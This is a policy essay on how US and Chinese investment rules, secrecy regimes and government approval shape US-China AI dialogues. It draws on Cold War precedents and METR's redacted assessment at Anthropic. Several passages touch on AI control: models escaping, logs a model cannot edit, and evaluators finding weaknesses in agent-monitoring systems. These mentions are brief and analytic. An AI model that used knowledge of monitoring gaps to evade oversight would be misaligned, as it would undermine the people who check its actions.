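Most engineers at AI companies have no federal grant to lose, but both governments now restrict how their employers raise money, buy firms and open laboratories across the two countries. These rules affect researchers because such deals bring people together. An investor with a board seat hears about a company's technical problems several times a year, engineers from both countries work in the same building at a joint laboratory, and an acquisition makes them colleagues.

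Some prominent people in AI got to know the other country's industry by working for its companies. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in the early 2000s and was later president of Baidu. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worked at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014 and 2015. Such jobs leave people with former colleagues they can call, though neither man took the job for the sake of dialogue.

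### The American rule on outbound investment

Since 2 January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. The rule, 31 CFR Part 850, comes from the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). The Treasury explains that, besides money, American investment often brings "intangible benefits", such as prestige, help with management, and access to talent networks and markets.

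But the rule restricts only deals, not the benefits themselves. It applies when a "US person" buys shares in a Chinese company that does specified kinds of work, or acquires a right to buy them later. It also covers loans that carry a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors, joint ventures with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world, new operations in China that would do such work, and stakes in foreign funds likely to invest in such work. The rule doesn't cover free advice from an American investor to a founder in China, hiring, co-authorship or ordinary customer contracts.

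"US person" includes anyone in the United States. A Chinese citizen who works at a Californian AI company on a visa is therefore a US person, and the rule applies if she invests in a former classmate's start-up in Beijing. Because she has neither American citizenship nor a green card, she is also a "person of a country of concern". Read literally, the rule could also cover a joint venture between her and an American colleague.

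For AI, the rule bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days of completion. The main test is how much computation the Chinese company uses to train a system. The rule bans the deal if the figure is above 10^25 operations and requires notice if it is between 10^23 and 10^25. A common estimate of training computation is six times the product of a model's active parameters and its training tokens (fragments of text). DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On computation alone, an American could have bought a stake in DeepSeek after that model, but would have had to notify the Treasury.

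An American executive at a foreign company must also stay out of any deal the rule would forbid an American to make. If a London firm wants to buy a stake in a Chinese developer above the higher threshold, the firm's American director can't negotiate with the developer, comment on the documents or vote.

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), an October 2026 proposal to revise the programme, reports that investors filed about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year, for semiconductors and AI together. When the Treasury wrote the original rule, it assumed an upper limit of 318 a year. The low number may mean that investors have withdrawn, but some may also have failed to report, and the Treasury has been looking for such cases.

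### The fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The law adds countries, including Russia and Iran, and technologies, such as hypersonic systems. It also provides $150 million for enforcement and lets the president sanction certain foreign companies, according to the law firm Covington (2025). According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the investment provisions take effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by 13 March 2027. Until then, Part 850 applies.

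Covington read the act as mainly locking in the existing rule, but the Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 goes much further. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) says the proposal would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", the administration's new term for AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the term covers almost anything that runs on a model, including agent software and industrial robots. The Treasury dropped the computation thresholds because it thinks AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models.

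| The Chinese company's AI work | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if mostly on biological sequence data) | Ban | Ban |
| System solely or intentionally for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Training takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations | Notice | Ban |
| System for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Notice | Ban |
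| Any other AI system | Usually no restriction | Ban |

Under the present rule, a deal that would otherwise only require notification is banned if the company involved is on the Entity List or certain other government lists. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the proposed rule would apply only to deals above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. They quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, who argues that capital can speed up military development as surely as technology transfer can. His argument is stronger for a young company short of money than for Alibaba, which can finance its own research.

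Investment law could also directly affect a technical proposal, such as a Track II group's recommendation that an American and a Chinese company set up a joint laboratory to test models before release. Part 850 covers joint ventures that will "develop" certain AI systems, and it defines "develop" to include testing prototypes. Testing an unreleased model above the higher threshold might therefore count as development and make the venture unlawful. If the laboratory built an AI tool to break into test networks, the companies would at least have to notify the Treasury. Under the proposed ban, building any AI system there could be unlawful.

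The companies could probably avoid the problem by running the same tests in separate laboratories and comparing scores, although export controls would still apply to any unpublished code they exchanged. Part 850 also exempts official US government business, including work by federal grantees and contractors, so the government could commission a joint laboratory.

### Beijing's approval of American capital

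China has also begun to restrict American investment in its technology companies. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that Chinese agencies had told several private firms to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The agencies included the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Moonshot AI and StepFun, which both develop large language models, were among the firms.

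Regulators had also decided that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Reuters first wrote that regulators had "told" ByteDance this, then corrected its summary to say they had "decided on" it. The information came from unnamed sources, and neither the agencies nor the companies responded to Bloomberg's questions.

The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes the policy as the mirror image of the American rule. The two are similar, but the US thresholds are public, while the Chinese guidance reached companies privately and left the decision to officials. The guidance also reversed earlier policy. Bloomberg notes that Beijing had for years encouraged ambitious firms to seek foreign partners, and that American pension funds and university endowments supplied much of the venture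 capital behind China's technology sector for two decades.

StepFun is now unwinding its overseas entities and moving its capital into China. If the Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged, Chinese officials will have few American investments in private AI companies left to approve.

### Manus

Both governments have objected to the financing or sale of the AI company Manus. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus, an AI agent that could browse the internet and write reports, in March 2025. A month later the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million. The US Treasury opened an inquiry into whether the investment broke the outbound rule. In July the company moved its Chinese staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs.

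Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Some in China saw the sale as a model for start-ups with global ambitions, while others complained that the country had lost valuable technology to a rival. Beijing soon opened an investigation into illegal foreign investment and technology exports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China.

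Within weeks of Bloomberg's April report, Beijing blocked the sale on national security grounds, although Manus was by then a Singapore company and Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. The law firm Withers calls this China's first public block of a foreign acquisition on economic security grounds. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down. Meanwhile, the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

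Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company also said it would delete some users' data from the period since the purchase. By early September Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, were running the company. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unresolved, with Tencent under discussion as the largest shareholder. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji may now leave China.

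The US government also appears to have learned from the Manus case. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury struggled to justify its inquiry into Benchmark's investment once Manus had moved to Singapore. The October proposal would cover companies under Chinese "control or direction" and would take into account where they do their main business. A founder with ties to both countries can therefore no longer count on a Singapore address to satisfy either government.

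### What a company researcher may still do

Neither country's investment rules forbid company researchers from attending unofficial meetings. The American engineer who helped draft the incident form isn't investing when she discusses it with someone from Moonshot, and her counterpart isn't accepting American capital, which would require approval. Other rules may stop them from meeting, such as China's travel approvals or an employer's confidentiality terms.

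The investment rules mainly remove a contact who might have introduced the two engineers before the meeting. An American investor on Moonshot's board could have told an organiser which of its engineers understood the monitoring systems and would speak frankly. Without that investor, the organiser has to start with a published email address or a request to the company's public affairs office. The loss is hard to measure because nobody records the invitations that organisers would have sent if they had known whom to invite. It is also easy to exaggerate, since most investors aren't engineers and a board member with money at stake in a company may be a poor judge of its safety record.

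Contracts can bring companies into closer technical contact than shareholdings do, and many remain lawful. For example, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the October proposal would not restrict drug companies' licensing deals with Chinese firms. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its Kimi K3 model on their cloud services, according to *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026). It wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue. A revenue share under a service contract is probably neither equity nor a joint venture, so Part 850 would not apply.

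A hosting agreement would give engineers on both sides a commercial reason to decide who warns whom when a model fails or an attacker gets in. The incident form addresses much the same problem.

The larger threat to such contact comes from sanctions. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by secretly training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Moonshot denied that this explained K3's performance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were under consideration for companies that secretly distilled models in this way. An Entity List designation would not restrict ordinary conversation. But if the Treasury put Moonshot on its SDN list of blocked parties, the organisers of a dialogue would need legal advice before paying for a Moonshot engineer's hotel.

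### Cold War companies

American and Soviet technology companies had almost no owners in common, so neither government had much joint ownership to break up. For most of the Cold War, foreigners could not legally own a share of a Soviet enterprise. A January 1987 decree allowed joint ventures but at first limited the foreign partner to 49 per cent. By then, American and Soviet scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences for almost thirty years.

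The United States restricted lending to Moscow under the Johnson Act of 1934, which barred most private loans to foreign governments that had defaulted on debts to Washington. Officials applied it to the Soviet Union because the Bolsheviks had repudiated Russia's earlier debts. Congress passed the act to pressure debtors, not to protect technology.

Some American companies had technical dealings with the Soviet state. In 1973 Control Data, a maker of large computers, signed a ten-year agreement on scientific and technical cooperation with the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology. The agreement allowed its engineers to meet Soviet specialists, but export controls limited what the company could supply, and neither side owned part of the other.

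Today's investment rules restrict contact through shared ownership, which Soviet-era channels never had. Those channels still carried proposals, so a useful dialogue doesn't require shared ownership. Their organisers relied on the academies of sciences for introductions, and the Soviet academy answered to the same state that employed the weapons scientists. A Chinese university has no authority over the staff of Moonshot or DeepSeek. Without business contacts, an American organiser who wants to invite a company engineer will probably have to ask a Chinese professor or official to suggest one, and may get someone the authorities trust rather than someone who has worked on the monitoring systems.

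## Secrecy and clearances: whether participants know the restricted facts

An engineer allowed to attend a meeting may know how long her company takes to notice an escaped model but be forbidden to tell anyone. She can still steer the group away from an unrealistic deadline without giving the figure. American scientists with access to nuclear secrets did much the same in talks with Soviet colleagues.

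### Classified information and restricted data

The US government grades its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do. Presidents set the rules by executive order, and officials apply them to decide what to classify. To read a secret, a person needs a clearance at the right grade and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that information. For example, a submarine expert with a top secret clearance can't read secret files on codebreaking unless their work requires it.

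The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category for atomic secrets, "restricted data", which covers the making and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and its use to generate power. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes such information as "born secret", because the law classifies it from the moment somebody creates it. In the government's view, this includes what a private citizen works out from public sources. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, written by a journalist who had never held a clearance. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

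To see restricted data, a scientist needed a "Q" clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme. Investigators interviewed the applicant's neighbours and former employers, and the commission judged the applicant's character, associations and loyalty.

A cleared scientist who met a Soviet colleague could talk about anything in the open literature, but could not disclose a secret, even if the colleague probably knew it already, or confirm a newspaper's account of it. This duty continued after the scientist left the job, and sometimes it covered a whole subject. The United States didn't publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from space, so for years Americans who knew how well satellites could count missile silos had to keep quiet about it, even with Soviet scientists whose country had its own satellites. The arms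 agreements of 1972 don't mention satellites by name and refer only to "national technical means of verification".

Officials also restricted some unclassified conversations. By the early 1980s, according to the National Research Council, American visas for Soviet exchange visitors increasingly came with limits on the topics their hosts could discuss. The hosts argued, with little success, that the United States would gain from the exchange because the American work was already published while the Soviet research was largely unknown.

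Governments could also declassify research. In 1958, two years after Kurchatov's lecture at Harwell, the United States and the Soviet Union both declassified parts of their nuclear fusion research and shared the results publicly. Wallerstein notes that this is generally credited with advancing the field considerably.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets, and in December the commission suspended his clearance. The charges concerned his communist friends and relatives, his false statements to security officers during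 the war, and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out. In 2022 the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's records and duties, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

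Oppenheimer kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton, could still speak in public, and still knew everything he had learned at Los Alamos. But he couldn't read new classified reports or sit on the committees that discussed them, so his knowledge went out of date and officials had much less reason to consult him. The commission had also listed his policy advice among the charges, which was a warning to other advisers that they would have to explain any opposition to a weapon as well as any meetings with Soviet colleagues.

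### Cleared scientists in the unofficial talks

Some scientists who had done secret weapons work met their Soviet counterparts anyway. Richard Garwin, who had turned the idea of the hydrogen bomb into the design that the United States tested in 1952, served twice on the President's Science Advisory Committee. He also attended Pugwash conferences and joined the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee when it began in 1980. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had worked on the wartime bomb project as a student, sat on the same presidential committee in the early 1960s while meeting Soviet academicians through Pugwash. Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired the academy's committee from 1985, had helped Los Alamos find ways to measure the force of the first atomic explosions.

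The academy's committee held its talks with its Soviet counterpart in private. The National Research Council reports that an exploratory meeting in June 1981 brought together people with long experience of security affairs, and that regular meetings began in January 1982.

Jack Ruina's example shows how a clearance could help in such a meeting without anyone disclosing a secret. He had directed ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the research on missile defence. At the Pugwash conference in India in January 1964, he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because an attacker can usually add warheads and decoys for less than a defender spends on stopping them. The argument needed only public physics and some arithmetic, so a physicist outside the government could have made it too, but would have had to worry that some secret radar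 had already made it obsolete. Ruina had seen the secret programmes and knew that no such radar existed.

The secrecy rules stopped Ruina from describing American radars to Soviet scientists, but they also gave the United States a group of people who could make an unclassified proposal knowing that no secret contradicted it. In Washington, those people could then use the classified facts to defend the proposal to officials who also had clearances.

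The system had drawbacks. Soviet listeners couldn't check an American insider's judgment and had to rely on his reputation. A scientist who had spent twenty years on secret committees might also share their assumptions, or be reluctant to say anything that put his clearance at risk. A clearance alone didn't stop an American from travelling, but Soviet insiders needed exit permission. Lev Artsimovich, who had worked on separating uranium for the Soviet bomb, was one of the insiders who attended Pugwash.

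### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon as a safety device. A crew can move and maintain the weapon but can't arm it without a code held by higher authorities. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had easy access to some of the weapons.

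American officials wanted the Soviet Union to fit similar locks, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a public speech about the locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan. He explained what they did and why they reduced the danger, but their design stayed secret. The Soviet Union later developed coded locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

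The principle behind the lock was safe to share because it revealed almost nothing about American weapons. Wiring diagrams would have shown a thief how to bypass the lock, and perhaps how the warhead fired. The principle was also more useful to the Soviets than the diagrams, because their engineers had to fit the lock to Soviet warheads and their generals would not have trusted one built to an American design. But American officials couldn't tell whether the Soviets had used the idea well.

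In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with later ones and argues that whether rivals share safety technology depends partly on how complicated it is. Officials could pass on the idea of an early lock in a speech. More complex systems also involve know-how that people pick up only by working together, so sharing them requires long contact between weapons scientists, who must trust one another not to use that contact for spying. American and Russian laboratories built up such contact in the 1990s. China also wanted help with locks in that decade, but the United States withheld it.

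Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in the American laboratories' contacts with both countries. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) says that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. The Chinese and American laboratories cooperated on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, but the programme stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

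Some AI safety ideas are like the lock. For example, an AI company can tell a rival to store records of a model's actions where the model can't edit them. This advice reveals little, whereas the full design of a monitoring system would show an attacker which actions it misses. The comparison is limited, because in AI the general idea is sometimes the valuable part. If a company has found that a certain kind of training works, one sentence could save a competitor months of failed experiments. Principles are easy to share when they concern only safety, but many AI methods make a model both safer and more capable.

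### Company secrets

Contracts protect most of the important secrets in AI. An employee signs a confidentiality agreement and can lose her job or face a lawsuit if she breaks it. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

| | Classified information | Restricted data | AI company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is secret | An official decided so | The law makes it so from creation | The company keeps it private |
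| How an insider gets access | Clearance and need to know | The same, usually with a Q clearance | A job or an access agreement |
| Who can release it | The government | The government | The company |

A company can release its secrets much faster than a government can. With one email, a manager could let the American engineer discuss detection times in Singapore, though export controls might still apply to any technology she explained. But the government normally can't give her that permission if the company refuses, and the company can have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to national security, such as embarrassment or a pending lawsuit.

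Under the general rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that somebody produces for it, so it can't simply classify what the companies know. Atomic information is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret as soon as it is created. GE Hitachi, a private company, planned to enrich uranium using a laser method whose details were classified, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether the company could have kept those details from foreign governments for decades. No equivalent law makes a new AI training method secret as soon as it is created.

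Clearances therefore cover only the parts of AI where companies and the government work together. Since 2024, for example, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to find out whether they could help someone build a bomb. The government's share of the secrets grew in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a framework for checking leading models for national security risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, Associated Press). The order also created a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Defense One, 2026).

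This could affect the incident form, because the two engineers might want its severity scale to depend partly on how capable the escaped model is. If the best American measure of capability is a classified score, an engineer who knows it can't put it on the form. She can propose a public test instead, and her access would help her choose one that ranks models in roughly the same order as the classified score. She would be in Ruina's position, as long as suggesting the test didn't reveal the secret results.

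### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies occasionally let outsiders see their secrets. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training and test scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

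The public got that conclusion without most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public and used it to cut a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material removed.

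Anthropic's motive is believable, because figures showing which research methods work would help any competitor, including Chinese ones. Without those figures, a Chinese expert can read METR's estimate but can't check it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

An earlier document shows how much an outsider can miss. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"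 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two versions differed little numerically, but negotiators working on a warning system would want to know that a threshold might already have been passed.

METR's staff resemble the cleared scientists of the Cold War, since they know the restricted facts and can publish conclusions based on them. Their position is weaker, though, because Anthropic decides whether to invite them back, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing and a vote on Oppenheimer's clearance, but an evaluator whom a company stops inviting has no one to appeal to.

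Officials may not know the facts either. A president in 1962 could ask his advisers what the secret tests had shown, because the government owned the results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), Mowshowitz endorsed another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what METR had seen. An official who receives a proposal may therefore have to ask a company whether the proposal is sound, and the company may have an interest in the answer.

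### Vetting AI company staff in 2026

By late 2026, the United States had taken some steps to control who may know AI companies' secrets. Under the June executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government access to their models for 30 days before release. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements among the conditions for that access. It also says the order creates no mandatory licence for new models.

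The White House announced a further order and an agreement with the industry on 29 September. Two weeks later, the administration had still not published its framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell, among other things, who may see the framework or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it restricts such sharing, it could rule out a joint test of an unreleased model, even if both companies wanted the test.

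Several writers outside the government have pressed for tighter control of staff. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American companies can keep hiring the best foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that in October, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, researchers called for stricter limits on what employees can access. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility, "not a private business decision", which suggests that the companies still made many of their own security decisions.

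Vetting would probably make contact with China harder at first. An employee who has to report her foreign contacts may avoid having any, and a company that vets people by risk may count a Chinese co-author against them. But a good system could eventually help communication, as clearances did, by identifying people whom the government trusts with the facts. Officials might be readier to listen when such a person came back from a meeting in Singapore with a proposal. That depends on whether the rules let vetted people attend such meetings and tell them what they may say. If the system only counted foreign contacts, the engineers who know the facts would not attend.

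### How much the participants know

Critics of AI dialogues often complain that participants don't know enough. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody seems to have counted how many participants have worked inside a leading developer or seen its unpublished data. A paper on AI in nuclear command from CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, gives some support, finding that missing technical details and poor AI terminology often hinder productive discussion. But the paper covers one specialised subject, and a good teacher would help with terminology more than an insider would. The Track II group on the digital economy that met in Beijing in 2025 included people from industry, though people can work in industry without having seen a monitoring system.

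Nuclear specialists can still find informed counterparts more easily than AI researchers can. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held a Track II dialogue on nuclear security at a centre outside Beijing. One of the hosts, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, also runs the site, and technical institutes took part. Organisers of nuclear dialogues can therefore invite the state body that does the work, while organisers of AI dialogues have to invite a company.

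A common reply, which has considerable merit, is that AI needs insiders less than nuclear physics did because AI researchers publish so much of their work. A nuclear scientist without a clearance couldn't examine a warhead, but any laboratory with enough computers can download a leading Chinese open-weight model, test it and compare results with a laboratory in another country. The methods for such tests are also mostly public. Two professors who have never worked for an AI company could write a sound standard for measuring whether a model helps people make weapons, and show that it works by trying it on open models.

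Outsiders can learn much less from publications about a company's internal operations. They can't tell from model weights how many people watch internal systems at night, or how often an alarm is false. The most capable American models are also closed, and companies use some of them internally before anyone outside can test them. A proposal about warning deadlines depends on these facts. So the reply works well for a measurement standard but poorly for the incident form's 24-hour deadline, which even two excellent professors could easily get wrong.

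Former employees can fill part of the gap, but their knowledge becomes outdated faster than a weapons designer's did. What Garwin learned in 1951 about how a hydrogen bomb works was still true in 1981. An engineer who left an AI company two years ago may never have seen the systems that now monitor its models, and METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic suggests that such knowledge goes out of date sooner than it used to.

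Outside evaluators may be better placed. METR has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and its partner Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system during a three-week exercise. Somebody who had done that work could read a draft of the form and say that 24 hours was too short, without naming a company or describing a weakness, if the access agreements allowed even that. It is unclear whether any Chinese evaluator has seen as much inside DeepSeek or Moonshot. If none has, the Chinese half of the group would have to take the deadline on trust or find a company engineer who is allowed to travel.

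## Government approval of the participants

Official approval is a state's authorisation for its experts to take part in an exchange. It affects whom each speaker represents and whether anyone in that speaker's government will hear the reply. People at unofficial meetings try to work out both, because even a well-informed engineer may be saying only what a ministry wants the other country to hear. The Soviet Union required approval for every scientist it sent abroad, while American scientists mostly went as private citizens. It is harder to tell whom Chinese participants in AI dialogues represent, because some work for state bodies and others for private companies.

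### The agreements of 1958 and 1959

In the mid-1950s a few Soviet scientists began attending conferences in the West again. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, this contact soon became official and strategic. On 27 January 1958, after three months of negotiation, the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. The National Research Council notes that the Soviet side proposed the part about the academies of sciences.

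American academics had wanted universities to make their own arrangements, with the governments only helping. Robert Byrnes, a historian who had helped run the American universities' side of the exchanges, recounts in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (1976) how Moscow insisted that the agreements identify and approve every programme. Each government was to choose its own participants. The State Department apparently assumed that the Soviet government would admit everyone the Americans named, but Moscow refused 55 of the 390 young American scholars nominated between 1958 and 1969.

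The academies signed their own agreement on 9 July 1959. Under the agreement, as reprinted by the National Research Council, each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to lecture and observe research, at least half of them academy members. For a second group, who came to study particular work, the sending academy had to give three months' notice of each visitor's research problem, preferred dates and the institutions the visitor hoped to see. If the host academy accepted, the sending academy then gave ten days' notice of the visitor's departure.

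According to the appendices, the Soviet academy asked for places in automatic control, information theory and gas dynamics, while the American academy asked for places in probability, cosmic rays and the study of lakes.

Early visits lasted a few weeks, and by the late 1960s some lasted a year. The exchange required Soviet approval, but the United States also had to pay its half of the costs. Visits later fell from 167 to 50 person-months a year, which the National Research Council attributes to American budget cuts. That explanation is plausible because the academy's protest over Sakharov did not affect individual visits, but American visa restrictions were also tightening.

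Approval from one Soviet office didn't bind the others. Byrnes reports that on four occasions the education ministry accepted an American and the foreign ministry then refused the visa. In one of these cases, the education ministry first said that the American's equipment was being overhauled, then that a Chinese scholar was using the laboratory. It then offered a different institution and finally stopped answering letters. In 1966 the agriculture ministry called three Soviet participants home from the United States without telling the education ministry.

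### Choosing and debriefing Soviet visitors

Soviet scholars needed approval for their research plans as well as permission to leave the country. *Academic Détente* (Zhuk, 2013) draws on exchange files, memoirs and more than seventy interviews to describe the process for Soviet specialists on the United States under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982. A scholar's department discussed the research plan, and the institution recommended the trip to the education ministry. The KGB then usually checked the plan and the itinerary, including the names of the American libraries and archives.

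After returning, the scholar had to submit an academic report to the head of department and, within a month, a second report to the KGB. The second report described the people and research centres visited, along with political and economic conditions in the United States. The KGB often also invited the scholar to a "special conversation" and might propose further collaboration.

Refusing to cooperate with the KGB limited the historian Nikolai Bolkhovitinov's travel abroad. Before his first American trip in 1968, a KGB officer hinted that they might work together, and Bolkhovitinov pretended not to understand. When he came back, he reported to his institute's international office but deliberately not to the officer. His supervisor, a former KGB man, kept his American visits in the 1970s to a month or less. After a conference in Alaska in 1979, a fellow delegate denounced him for meeting Americans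 in secret, and he did not travel abroad again until 1986.

Zhuk studied Soviet historians of the United States, whose subject was politically sensitive, so his findings may overstate the pressure on Soviet physicists. But the Corson panel, the National Academy of Sciences' 1982 inquiry into technology leaks, found that Moscow sometimes told scientists on the exchange to gather information outside their agreed fields. Their American hosts couldn't easily tell whether a visitor was asking a question out of curiosity or on assignment.

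### Soviet delegates at Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences were held without an intergovernmental agreement. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned of nuclear war. Twenty-two participants from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, attended the first conference in Nova Scotia in July 1957. An international Continuing Committee planned later meetings and sent the invitations, while national groups found the participants. Byrnes counts one to three small, largely confidential conferences a year, attended by about a thousand different scientists by 1974, few of them young. The organisers sent their agenda and occasional statements to the major governments.

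In Moscow, the Academy of Sciences ran the national group and the Communist Party supervised it. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020), a study based on the Soviet group's records, shows that the leadership of the party's Central Committee approved all four members of the first delegation. Three were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially an interpreter and aide but monitored the meeting for the KGB.

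The delegation's head, the chemist Alexander Topchiev, was a vice-president of the Academy and a former deputy minister. A month after the conference he reported to the Academy's governing board that there had been fierce political disagreements, but that scientists from different systems could find "a common language" on matters vital to mankind. Lüscher thinks Topchiev reported the disagreements to show that he had conceded nothing, and mentioned the common language to justify sending him again.

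The party also wanted publicity from the meetings. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko suggested using the scientists' movement to reinforce Soviet demands for disarmament, and on 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference in Moscow. By 13 August, on the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's proposal for a nuclear test ban without inspections.

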